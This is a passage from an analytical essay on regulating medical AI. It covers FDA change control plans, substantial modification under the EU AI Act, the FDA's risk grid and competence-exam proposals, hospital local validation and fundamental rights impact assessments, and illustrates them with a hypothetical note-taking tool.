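Loosening every limit would be a poor response, because it would give untested answers the authority of a medical device. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health has no real safeguards against widespread use beyond its stated purpose, and that the FDA should intervene. A hospital can't wait for the FDA, but it can give staff an approved general tool that protects patient data and tell them which questions to use it for.

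The maker can help by writing refusals that direct doctors to a reliable source, such as "This tool does not cover children's doses. Use the hospital's paediatric formulary." A bare apology leaves the chatbot as the quickest alternative. The maker can also count how often doctors rephrase a refused question or close the tool straight after a refusal. If many do so after valid requests, the filter is probably too strict. If doctors keep asking about children's doses, the maker should reconsider the stated purpose, as it would for any systematic off-label use.

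## When does a change create a new intended use?

A maker that reconsiders its stated purpose will usually have to change the product too. It probably updates the product every few weeks anyway, and most updates leave the intended use alone. Regulators need a way to pick out the ones that don't, and the answer depends partly on who makes the change. For the note-taking tool, there are four main cases:

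- The maker retrains the model on another year of consultations so that it misses fewer symptoms. The stated use stays the same.
- The maker adds a function, such as listing possible causes of chest pain. The existing statement excludes this, so the maker needs a new one and new evidence.
- The company that supplies the language model replaces it with a newer version. Nobody has decided to change the tool's purpose, but the tool may now behave in ways the maker hasn't tested.
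- A hospital starts using the list of causes to decide which patients its cough clinic sees first. The software is exactly as the maker released it, and only the hospital's purpose is new.

### Change plans in the United States

An American device maker normally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes this step for changes the maker can describe in advance. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency issued again in August 2025 according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), recommends three parts:

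- a description of the modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks.

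The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release a change listed in the plan without asking again, provided it follows the protocol. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and selling it is then illegal.

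Under section 515C, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA adds that the changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, which specify the disease and the patients. The agency would have difficulty judging in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for a new disease or group of patients. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional device the software can work with.

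The agency's skin lesion example shows how the limit works. The software helps primary care providers assess lesions, and its maker can add smartphones without a new submission if their cameras meet the specifications in its plan. The maker would need a new submission to switch to a heat-sensing camera, which the plan doesn't mention. It would also need one to offer the software directly to patients. The software would analyse lesions as it does now, but patient use would create risks that the maker didn't consider in the plan.

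### What UpDoc planned to change

The insulin app UpDoc has such a plan. In its decision summary, the FDA refers to six categories of planned change but lists only five. The last column below is my assessment, not the agency's.

| Category | Examples | Could it widen the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, maximum dose, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar | Not formally, though a higher maximum could bring in patients who need more insulin |
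| Insulin products | New insulins and updated dosing ranges | Hardly, unless a new insulin needs a different dosing schedule |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | Yes, in practice, because the app would make new kinds of decision |
| User interface | Spanish and Mandarin, new layouts and icons | Not formally, but new languages bring new users |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose sensors, other ways to log doses | No, if the same data arrive by another route |

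The dosing features are the hardest to fit within an unchanged intended use. If a patient has to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal, a bad estimate can produce a wrong dose at that meal. This is a different risk from that of adjusting a dose gradually in response to glucose readings. But UpDoc's indication covers "insulin treatment plan instructions," which is broad enough to include both. A maker with a broad indication can therefore put more into its plan than one with a narrow indication, even if the added features are equally risky.

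UpDoc must pass all its automated software tests after each change. Clinical experts review the change, and the company evaluates usability when the risk warrants it. The insulin calculation must remain deterministic, and changes must not alter "core clinical decision-making". Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

These conditions suit the data input category well, since a glucose reading from HealthKit either matches or doesn't. They are harder to apply to a sliding scale, which looks like a change to clinical decision-making unless that phrase means only that the clinician still sets the rules. For new languages, the FDA's summary gives no separate limit on how often the app may misrecognize a patient's speech. It also lists no category for replacing the language model behind the conversation, so a new model would need its own assessment.

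### How common are these plans?

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), with 15 of the 28 in radiology.

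The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right and covered the same devices, only 15 of the remaining 626 devices from 2023 and 2025 would have had plans, even though the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. The researchers probably used different lists of devices or counted plans differently. Either way, most makers don't have a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity, but it may be partly because few makers intend to update their models. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation.

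No one seems to have published a breakdown of the plans by type of change. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. For the rest, a hospital may not be able to find out what the maker can change or how it will be told about changes.

Makers seem to introduce new uses mainly through new submissions. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 1,227 FDA summaries of AI devices. The model classified about 30% as describing a change in intended use, condition or patients from the older device the maker used as its reference. Its answers on this question matched those of human reviewers only 70% of the time, so the 30% figure is rough.

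One example of a planned update is the retraining of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same overall sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. For patient subgroups, the maker instead compared it with the previous version to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse.

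If a maker updates a device repeatedly, it matters whether the maker compares each new version with the previous one or with the original. Suppose each version is allowed to detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases among women than the one before. Five updates could each pass and together reduce detection from 90% to 80%. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the maker prevents this gradual decline by comparing the updated model with the original device.

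### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

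Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented for the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. The minimum could lie anywhere between a phrase such as "periodic retraining on new data" and twenty pages of test criteria.

It is also unclear whether a change of purpose still counts as a substantial modification if the provider planned it. On one reading of Article 3(23), only unplanned changes count, whether they affect compliance or the purpose. Recital 128 suggests otherwise, because it treats a system as new when its intended purpose changes. I think the recital's reading is safer for a provider to follow. Under the other reading, a provider could list several future purposes at the start and add them later without showing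 that the system works for any of them.

Medical devices will also have to comply with device law, which has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. The manufacturer must ask its notified body to approve planned changes to the design or intended use. A chapter on AI published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, infers that a device may change within a "pre-defined change envelope" that the notified body has already assessed.

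The pending reform of EU device law would explicitly introduce predetermined change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* supports this only in part, because makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. It also says the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell static models, which can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

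### When somebody else makes the change

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can become the provider by making a substantial modification to a system or changing its purpose. It can be hard to tell when either has happened.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Hiring and promotion are both high-risk purposes, so the system stays in the same risk category, but the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

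The answer is less clear if the retailer makes only one small change. It might use the system for all its vacancies, including managers' jobs, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor built the cut-off into the product as an adjustable setting, so it should have assessed the range it allows. If it did, a change within that range seems more like ordinary use than a modification. Extending the system to managers' jobs is less clearly ordinary use, because the vendor had it assessed only for entry-level roles.

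For a general-purpose assistant, there may be no earlier assessment to compare the new use with. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. His paper's series received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, but the concern is reasonable because a small employer could not produce the technical documentation for a language model it only rents.

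The hospital that uses the cough list to prioritise patients is in a similar position to the retailer. If it puts this use in a written policy, it has arguably changed the tool's purpose. Under device law, a party that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's obligations, though health institutions may make such changes for their own patients under certain conditions. A single doctor's occasional use of the list when booking appointments is closer to ordinary off-label use.

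Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its separate guidelines on Article 25.

### A dementia detector that learns new diseases

These rules matter more in an example from the RAPS chapter. A manufacturer sells a device that detects frontotemporal dementia and keeps learning in use. The device then begins to detect dementia with Lewy bodies and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease as well. The chapter treats this as a new intended purpose that requires a new conformity assessment.

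The conclusion is sound, but the argument is missing a step. Under EU law, the intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's materials, which may not have changed. It helps to distinguish what the model can do, what the device reports, and what the manufacturer claims.

| What has happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recognise Lewy body dementia, but the device still reports only frontotemporal dementia | Same intended use, but the retraining must follow the plan | Same intended purpose, but the learning must stay within the assessed changes |
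| The device starts telling doctors that a patient may have Lewy body dementia | Outside the plan, and likely to need a new submission | An unplanned change that probably affects compliance, even without a new claim |
| The manufacturer advertises the new ability | New submission | New intended purpose and new assessment |

A close parallel from the FDA involves software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and has a plan that allows retraining to improve its accuracy. Its maker uses the same images to train it to recognise a collapsed lung, which it does as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. Despite these results, the new function is still outside the plan because the FDA never reviewed how the maker would test for that condition, so the maker needs a new submission.

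The dementia device's manufacturer could not easily have avoided this by planning ahead. In the US, a new disease would normally fall outside the indications for use. In the EU, even if the manufacturer could plan a change of purpose, the notified body would want evidence that the device detects Lewy body dementia. With that evidence, the manufacturer could have included the disease from the start. Evidence for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease would be even harder to get, because the disease affects only one or two people per million each year and a device learning in ordinary clinics would encounter very few confirmed cases.

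A simpler solution is to fix the list of diseases the device can report, whatever the model learns. The manufacturer could then study the new ability privately and apply to add it once the evidence was good enough. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set similar boundaries for automatic updates.

### Is an updated system still the same system?

Both American and European rules require someone to decide whether an updated system is still the one the regulator or notified body assessed. Ferrario treats this question as a version of an old philosophical problem about whether an object stays the same as its parts change. His main case is an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias, and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers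 also make their own changes. The provider says it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree.

Under Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same between two times only if it keeps all of the following:

- its function, meaning what its designers built it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, safety and fairness;
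- its trustworthiness level, an overall measure of how well it meets those commitments.

By this test, the triage system has probably become a new system, even though its accuracy is stable. The fairness constraints and the explanations changed its profile, unless the provider had planned for them. Small fluctuations need not matter, because Ferrario suggests dividing the overall measure into a few broad levels and reconsidering the assessment when a system moves from one level to another.

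Oddly, under this criterion, a system that improves enough to reach a higher level also no longer counts as the same system, even though it may comply better than before. Patients would gain little if every large improvement required a new assessment. Under the AI Act, it would be more sensible to ask whether the change puts compliance in doubt. Ferrario presents his work as a conceptual aid for auditors, not as a tested compliance procedure.

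### Testing the criterion on a silent model update

Suppose the supplier of the note-taking tool's language model replaces the model without telling the maker. The tool's function is the same, since the maker still designs it to draft notes and list causes of a long-lasting cough. The maker's commitments are also the same. Only the trustworthiness level may have changed, and nobody will know what it is until the maker runs its tests again.

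The results might look like this, using invented figures for 1,000 recorded consultations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that omit a symptom | 40 | 20 |
| Notes that suggest causes for something other than a cough | 5 | 30 |

The new model writes better notes but breaks the tool's stated limits six times as often. If the maker gives enough weight to completeness, the overall level could stay the same or rise, and Ferrario's criterion would not detect a problem. If the maker had listed "stays within the stated use" as a commitment with its own threshold, the failure would be obvious. The criterion is therefore only as good as the profile and weights the maker chooses. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify these choices in a standard format, so that an auditor could at least challenge them.

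Schnurr thinks whether a model replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the provider anticipated it in the initial assessment. Recital 128 mentions a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance, and replacing the language model seems at least as significant. A maker that hasn't planned for replacements should probably assume it needs a new assessment. Read literally, Article 25(1) might make the supplier the new provider, because it applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. That would be strange, since the supplier may not know the tool exists, and the Commission's guidelines could usefully rule it out.

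An American maker could try to include model replacements in its change plan. The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data and accepting new sources of input. They don't include switching to a completely different model, but the list isn't meant to be complete. The agency also expects test data to be separate from training data, which is difficult to prove when another company trained the model. The maker can reduce the problem by renting a fixed version, requiring notice of replacements in its contract, and running the same test set on each new version before accepting it.

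Even a planned and announced update can cause problems in another product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms now receive scores from a different range than the one their maker tested, and may miss patients who are deteriorating, although nobody has changed the alarm software. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. Because the hospital connected the two systems, it may be the only party able to notice that the alarms need testing again.

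## Can regulators assess competence and context instead of a fixed list of uses?

In the surgical risk score and ward alarm example, both products could stay within their stated intended uses while patients became less safe. Longer statements of intended use would not have helped much, because the providers may not have known that the hospital had connected the two systems. A regulator could instead examine competence, meaning how well a system handles the kinds of task it will face, much as medical boards examine doctors. Someone could also examine context by testing the system where people will use it.

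The FDA is considering an examination of competence. Hospitals and other deployers are mainly responsible for checking the context, and the EU's AI Act will require some of them to do their own assessment.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches the paper describes. Formal policy could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years after that.

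The agency would rate each function of a device on two axes. The first is activity, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone to act, giving information that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

The first six rows below are the FDA's examples, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) and by Innolitics. The last two rows apply the grid to the note-taking tool. The ratings are rough and relative.

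| Function | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Score the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Depend on what the reader does with the score |
| Suggest hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Information that directs action | Low |
| Advise whether chest pain needs emergency care | Information that directs action | High |
| Advise how to adjust long-acting insulin | Information that directs action | High |
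| Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower than for the stroke treatment |
| Start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Autonomous action | High |
| List causes of a long-lasting cough for a respiratory doctor | Mostly non-directive information | Moderate, if the doctor has already formed an opinion |
| Show the same list to the patient at home | Closer to directing action | Higher, since nobody checks it |

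The insulin row shows that the grid doesn't rank systems by autonomy alone, because an app that only tells patients how much to inject would still rank high. The FDA is also considering placing laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis, because users often can't check the basis for a number themselves.

The last two rows have the same output but different readers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk than functions for professionals. It also raises the question of generalists using a tool in place of specialists.

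In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes any presumption that patient-facing functions are riskier. It wants the risk rating to depend on what stands between a tool's output and a clinical decision. It argues that a tool for collecting points to discuss at a later appointment is much less risky than one that tells the patient to change a dose now.

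That distinction is sensible, but the appointment is a weaker safeguard than the Chamber implies. In the Chinese hospital experiment described earlier, a chatbot's advice to patients before their appointments changed what doctors prescribed and ordered. Regulators seem justified in presuming some extra risk until a maker shows that patients can use its product safely.

### How much the grid settles

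*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, matching consequences to the severity of harm and autonomy to its probability. The comparison holds only partly, because autonomy doesn't determine how often a tool is wrong. In the earlier dose calculation, removing the doctor's review would raise the share of wrong answers that hurt someone, but not the share of answers that are wrong. A supervised tool that is often wrong can therefore do more harm than an autonomous one that rarely is. The grid is a way to decide how much evidence to ask for, but it can't replace a risk analysis.

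The grid is incomplete even for that purpose. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how positions on the grid correspond to its three device classes, or how much evidence each region would require. The agency also doesn't use the grid to decide whether a function is a medical device, which is the question Numan and OpenAI faced with their explanations of test results.

The Chamber mainly complains that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and fears that sudden jumps in requirements would lead companies to design around the boundaries. For example, a maker could have a chatbot write "people with this symptom often go to hospital" instead of "go to hospital". The FDA regards directiveness as a continuum and would look at the substance. That is the right response to such rewording, but it makes a device's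 placement harder to predict. Testing how readers respond to each wording would provide better evidence than the wording itself.

### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA's reason for considering a competence approach is that nobody can test every input, which also made exhaustive testing of the lung cancer tool impossible. Medical schools have the same difficulty, so they test students on a sample of the cases they might meet in a career and then supervise them with real patients.

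The agency would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without involving any patients' care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker and the FDA would choose according to the intended use and risk. Besides the scope test described earlier, they include:

- how quickly the device recognises an emergency as a conversation unfolds, and whether it sends too many people to hospital;
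- whether it shows uncertainty when guidelines conflict or are out of date;
- whether it asks for missing information before settling on a diagnosis;
- whether it can adjust a dose for weight or kidney function and spot an impossible value;
- whether its answers hold up when the tester rephrases the question, repeats it or changes the order of the facts;
- how well it works for people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy;
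- for agents, whether they notice when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

As with the scope test, makers would test the finished product rather than the language model inside it, and they would set the pass criteria in advance. The graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

Good benchmark results would not be enough. The FDA describes five ways to confirm them clinically, in increasing order of rigour and of exposure for patients. For the note-taking tool they might look like this:

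| Method | What the maker would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the tool on recordings of past consultations | How doctors use the output |
| Shadow deployment | Run it in live clinics, but hide the output from staff | The same |
| Standardised patients | Have actors present set symptoms in consultations | Symptoms and habits of speech that the script leaves out |
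| Clinician adjudication | Have doctors judge its output on real cases | Hurried review, unless the judges work under clinic conditions |
| Prospective study | Let doctors use it in care and follow the patients | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The assessments of the methods in the right-hand column are not from the FDA's paper. Shadow deployment uses real consultations and can't hurt anyone, but it can't measure automation bias because no doctor sees the output. A tool whose safety depends on a doctor correcting its drafts would need at least one test in which doctors do this. The FDA reasonably says that not every device would require a prospective study, but simulated consultations with planted errors would provide this test and cost less than a full trial.

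### Compared with whom?

To set the pass mark in a "board exam" for generative AI medical devices, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to passages quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The comparison could involve the device alone or a clinician and device together, depending on the intended use.

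The choice of comparison could decide whether the tool passes. Suppose the cough list leaves out the true cause in 15 of 100 cases, while a typical general practitioner misses it in 20 and a respiratory specialist in 8. The tool passes when compared with the general practitioner but fails when compared with the specialist, who is its named user in the repaired statement. If the specialist and the tool together miss 6, the tool passes when that result is compared with the specialist working alone, provided that specialists keep forming their own opinion first.

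The FDA concedes that some of these studies may be too small for conventional measures of effectiveness, and asks how makers should set the sample size. Rare errors make this difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a serious error occurs less than once in 1,000 conversations, a maker would need about 3,000 conversations without one.

### The licensing proposals

The FDA's idea of examining devices the way doctors are examined comes from proposals that go further than the FDA's own. Innolitics names three: an article by Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in *JAMA*, and a paper on AI agents by Freyer and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine*.

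Blumenthal and Patel had already made the underlying argument in Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024). They argued that the usual method, in which a company shows that its product is safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes, won't work for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's description of two recent works that reach the same conclusion and propose a replacement modeled on the stages of a medical career: training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

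Under such a scheme, an AI system would earn the right to practise by passing the exam and completing the supervised period, and would keep it only by passing again later. Public reporting would let hospitals compare systems, which they can't easily do now. The case for a licence is strongest for a system that covers most of general practice, because its maker could never list every use in advance.

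Freyer and colleagues argue that current device law assumes narrow products under human oversight, which AI agents may not fit. They look first to flexibility within existing rules. In the longer term, they suggest that agents could qualify as doctors do, gaining autonomy step by step as they demonstrate safe performance. On the grid, an agent would start under a clinician's supervision and move towards autonomous action only for tasks on which it had a record of safe performance.

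The comparison with doctors is incomplete, because a broad medical licence is rarely the only limit on what a doctor does. An American hospital also grants each surgeon privileges for particular procedures, and can refuse them to someone with a valid licence. Doctors can lose their livelihood for practising outside their competence, and most know when to call a colleague. A language model faces no such penalty, and its makers have to build and test its ability to detect when a task is beyond it. If regulators copied the licence without the privileges, they would leave out the more specific control. If they copied both, they would again have something close to a list of intended uses, though one written by the hospital.

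Some doctors oppose the idea. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The resolution concerns AI that replaces a physician, so it would not necessarily conflict with an exam for a tool that a physician supervises.

### Do good exam results predict good practice?

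In the Oxford trial, neither the models' exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, which is a serious problem for any system that relies mainly on exams.

Exams work fairly well for humans partly because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. Someone who can answer a hard question about heart failure can almost certainly read a medication list. It is much less safe to assume this of a language model, which may do very well on one test and badly on another that looks similar to us. Its developer may also have trained it on the published questions. The FDA lists this problem, called contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks, along with saturation (when most systems score near the maximum) and unrepresentative cases. One remedy is for independent bodies to keep the test sets private, and the FDA asks whether such bodies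 could run parts of the assessment.

Clinical confirmation is meant to catch what the exam misses, but the maker has to know what to confirm. Lenz argues that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the requirements a maker sets before building its product, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write these for a device with open-ended outputs. She says that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment. She sees benchmarking and confirmation as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do.

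The Chamber, representing industry, takes a similar position. It wants the FDA to test performance on specific clinical tasks under a defined intended use, and to avoid claims of general "competency" that suggest human-like ability. These objections seem correct, because no single pass mark for "information gathering" could be right for every clinic. Suppose the note-taking tool fails to ask about weight loss in 5% of conversations. That might be acceptable in a travel clinic, but probably not in a cough clinic, where weight loss can be a sign of cancer.

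### Local validation in hospitals

A use-context assessment starts from the other end. Instead of asking what a system can do in general, a hospital asks whether it works with these patients, these staff and this record system. For the note-taking tool, a careful hospital might:

1. Compare its own patients, users and workflow with the maker's statement, and list the differences.
2. Run the tool silently on its own consultations for a few weeks.
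3. Have clinicians grade a sample of the drafts, with extra cases from groups that the maker tested less.
4. Let a few doctors use the tool, and count how many errors they correct.
5. Decide where staff may use it, and what would make the hospital stop.

The last of these resembles the way a hospital grants privileges to a surgeon. The second and fourth overlap with the FDA's clinical confirmation, but the maker wants to know whether the tool works in general, while the hospital wants to know whether it works in its own setting.

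In the best-known local check, which concerns an older kind of software, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a supplier of electronic records, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model ranked a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who didn't 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Chance would give 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

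This is one product at one hospital, and journals are more likely to publish a striking failure than a good result. Still, it shows that a widely used model can perform much worse than its maker reported, and that a hospital can discover this from records it already has.

Many hospitals don't check their predictive models for accuracy or bias. Using a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to run these evaluations. The percentages may have risen since 2023, but the survey didn't measure how good the evaluations were. Language models are also harder to check than a sepsis alert, because a draft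 note has no single correct version.

### Who has the capacity?

Hospitals also worry about the link between money and local evaluation. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written for nearly 5,000 member organisations, responded to an FDA request about performance in real use. According to 24x7 Magazine, the association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and to address resource shortages, particularly in rural hospitals and those that treat many poor patients.

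Small deployers are limited by sample size as well as money. Suppose a small clinic grades 100 drafts and finds serious errors in 5. The true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so the clinic would notice a very high error rate but couldn't tell whether the tool made serious errors twice as often there as in the maker's trial. A hundred clinics could detect that difference by pooling their results. This is an argument for regional or national bodies to organise local testing, rather than for leaving small deployers out.

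Hospitals and doctors also disagree with some academics about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. Smith and Price took nearly the opposite view, that hospitals should be responsible for much of this work because they control the final steps of implementation.

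Each side is right about different information. The maker knows how it trained and tested the product, and its supplier knows more about the underlying model. Another FDA idea would let model developers voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on matters such as training data and known failures in healthcare. Device makers could cite the file, but hospitals would not see it. Only the hospital knows that its doctors sign drafts at the end of the day, or that it feeds one system's scores into another. If the maker were solely responsible, nobody would be obliged to look for problems of that kind. Putting the burden on hospitals would force small ones to repeat tests that the maker could have done once.

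Differences in local values are another reason for some local control. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, according to RAPS, the informatics professor Peter Elkin argued that local governance of AI probably matters more than national governance because values are often local. One hospital may accept more false alarms to catch every emergency, while another with a crowded emergency department may not. A national exam can measure the rates of false alarms and missed emergencies, but not which balance is right for each hospital.

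### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The EU has written one form of context assessment into law. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to assess their risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

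Suppose a city council buys a system that flags benefit claims for further checks. Before using it, the council would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups could suffer, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
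- how staff will oversee the system, following the instructions for use;
- what the council will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The council then notifies the market surveillance authority of the result. It can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but has to update the information when something relevant changes. The provider couldn't know most of these items. It can report how often its system wrongly flags a claim, but not that this council stops payments during a check, or that a claimant waits six weeks for an appeal. The stopped payments and the wait may matter more to the claimant than a small difference in accuracy.

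Article 27 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most of medicine. A public hospital would need the assessment for a system that prioritises emergency patients, which Annex III lists, but not for the note-taking tool. A hospital that turned the cough list into a general queueing tool might not need an assessment either, even though the change would affect who gets care first.

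Deployers also don't have to pass the assessment. Under Article 27, they write it themselves and must notify the regulator of the results, but they don't need approval. Because the high-risk duties for Annex III don't apply until December 2027, there is no record yet of whether these assessments lead deployers to change their plans. A useful early study would count how many councils changed a procedure or abandoned a purchase because of an assessment. If almost none did, the requirement has probably become a formality.

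### Legal authority and the public comments

The FDA's approach may need new legislation. Lenz thinks its suggestions for development and premarket review fit within existing processes, but the controls after release may require new powers. Those powers matter because the agency is also considering whether to accept less certainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The states regulate medical practice, so it becomes less clear whether the states or the FDA should judge a device's competence as the device comes closer to practising medicine. At the 2024 meeting, some members of the FDA's advisory panel questioned whether the agency should be involved at all.

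The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The disagreement predates the paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

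### What still depends on a stated use

| Method | Can it replace a stated use? |
|---|---|
| Risk grid | Partly. It can rank functions without a list of diseases, but someone must define each function and its users |
| Benchmarks of general safety behaviour | Largely. Any medical system should recognise an emergency and admit uncertainty |
| Benchmarks of clinical skill | No. The pass mark depends on the task and the patients |
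| Clinical confirmation | No. The maker has to choose patients, users and a setting |
| A full licence | In principle, within a scope of practice that somebody must still define |
| Local validation | No, though it can reveal uses that the maker left out |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No. The deployer describes its process in line with the intended purpose |

Assessing competence adds most to the existing method in the second row, because a maker that tests only its stated use may never test for emergencies. The two approaches can also conflict there. The repaired statement for the note-taking tool excludes suggesting possible causes of chest pain. If a patient in the cough clinic mentions crushing chest pain and the doctor misses it, the tool would fail a test of emergency recognition by staying silent but go beyond its statement by speaking up. The maker could resolve this by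 adding a narrow exception that lets the tool alert the doctor to a possible emergency without suggesting a cause, and by testing how many false alarms that produces.

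## What can monitoring after release detect?

Suppose the maker adds the emergency alert, tests it and releases the note-taking tool. After that, the tool may get worse at its job, doctors may use it for something else, or it may hurt patients. These problems can happen separately. For example, the tool could stay accurate on coughs while more and more doctors ask it about children's doses.

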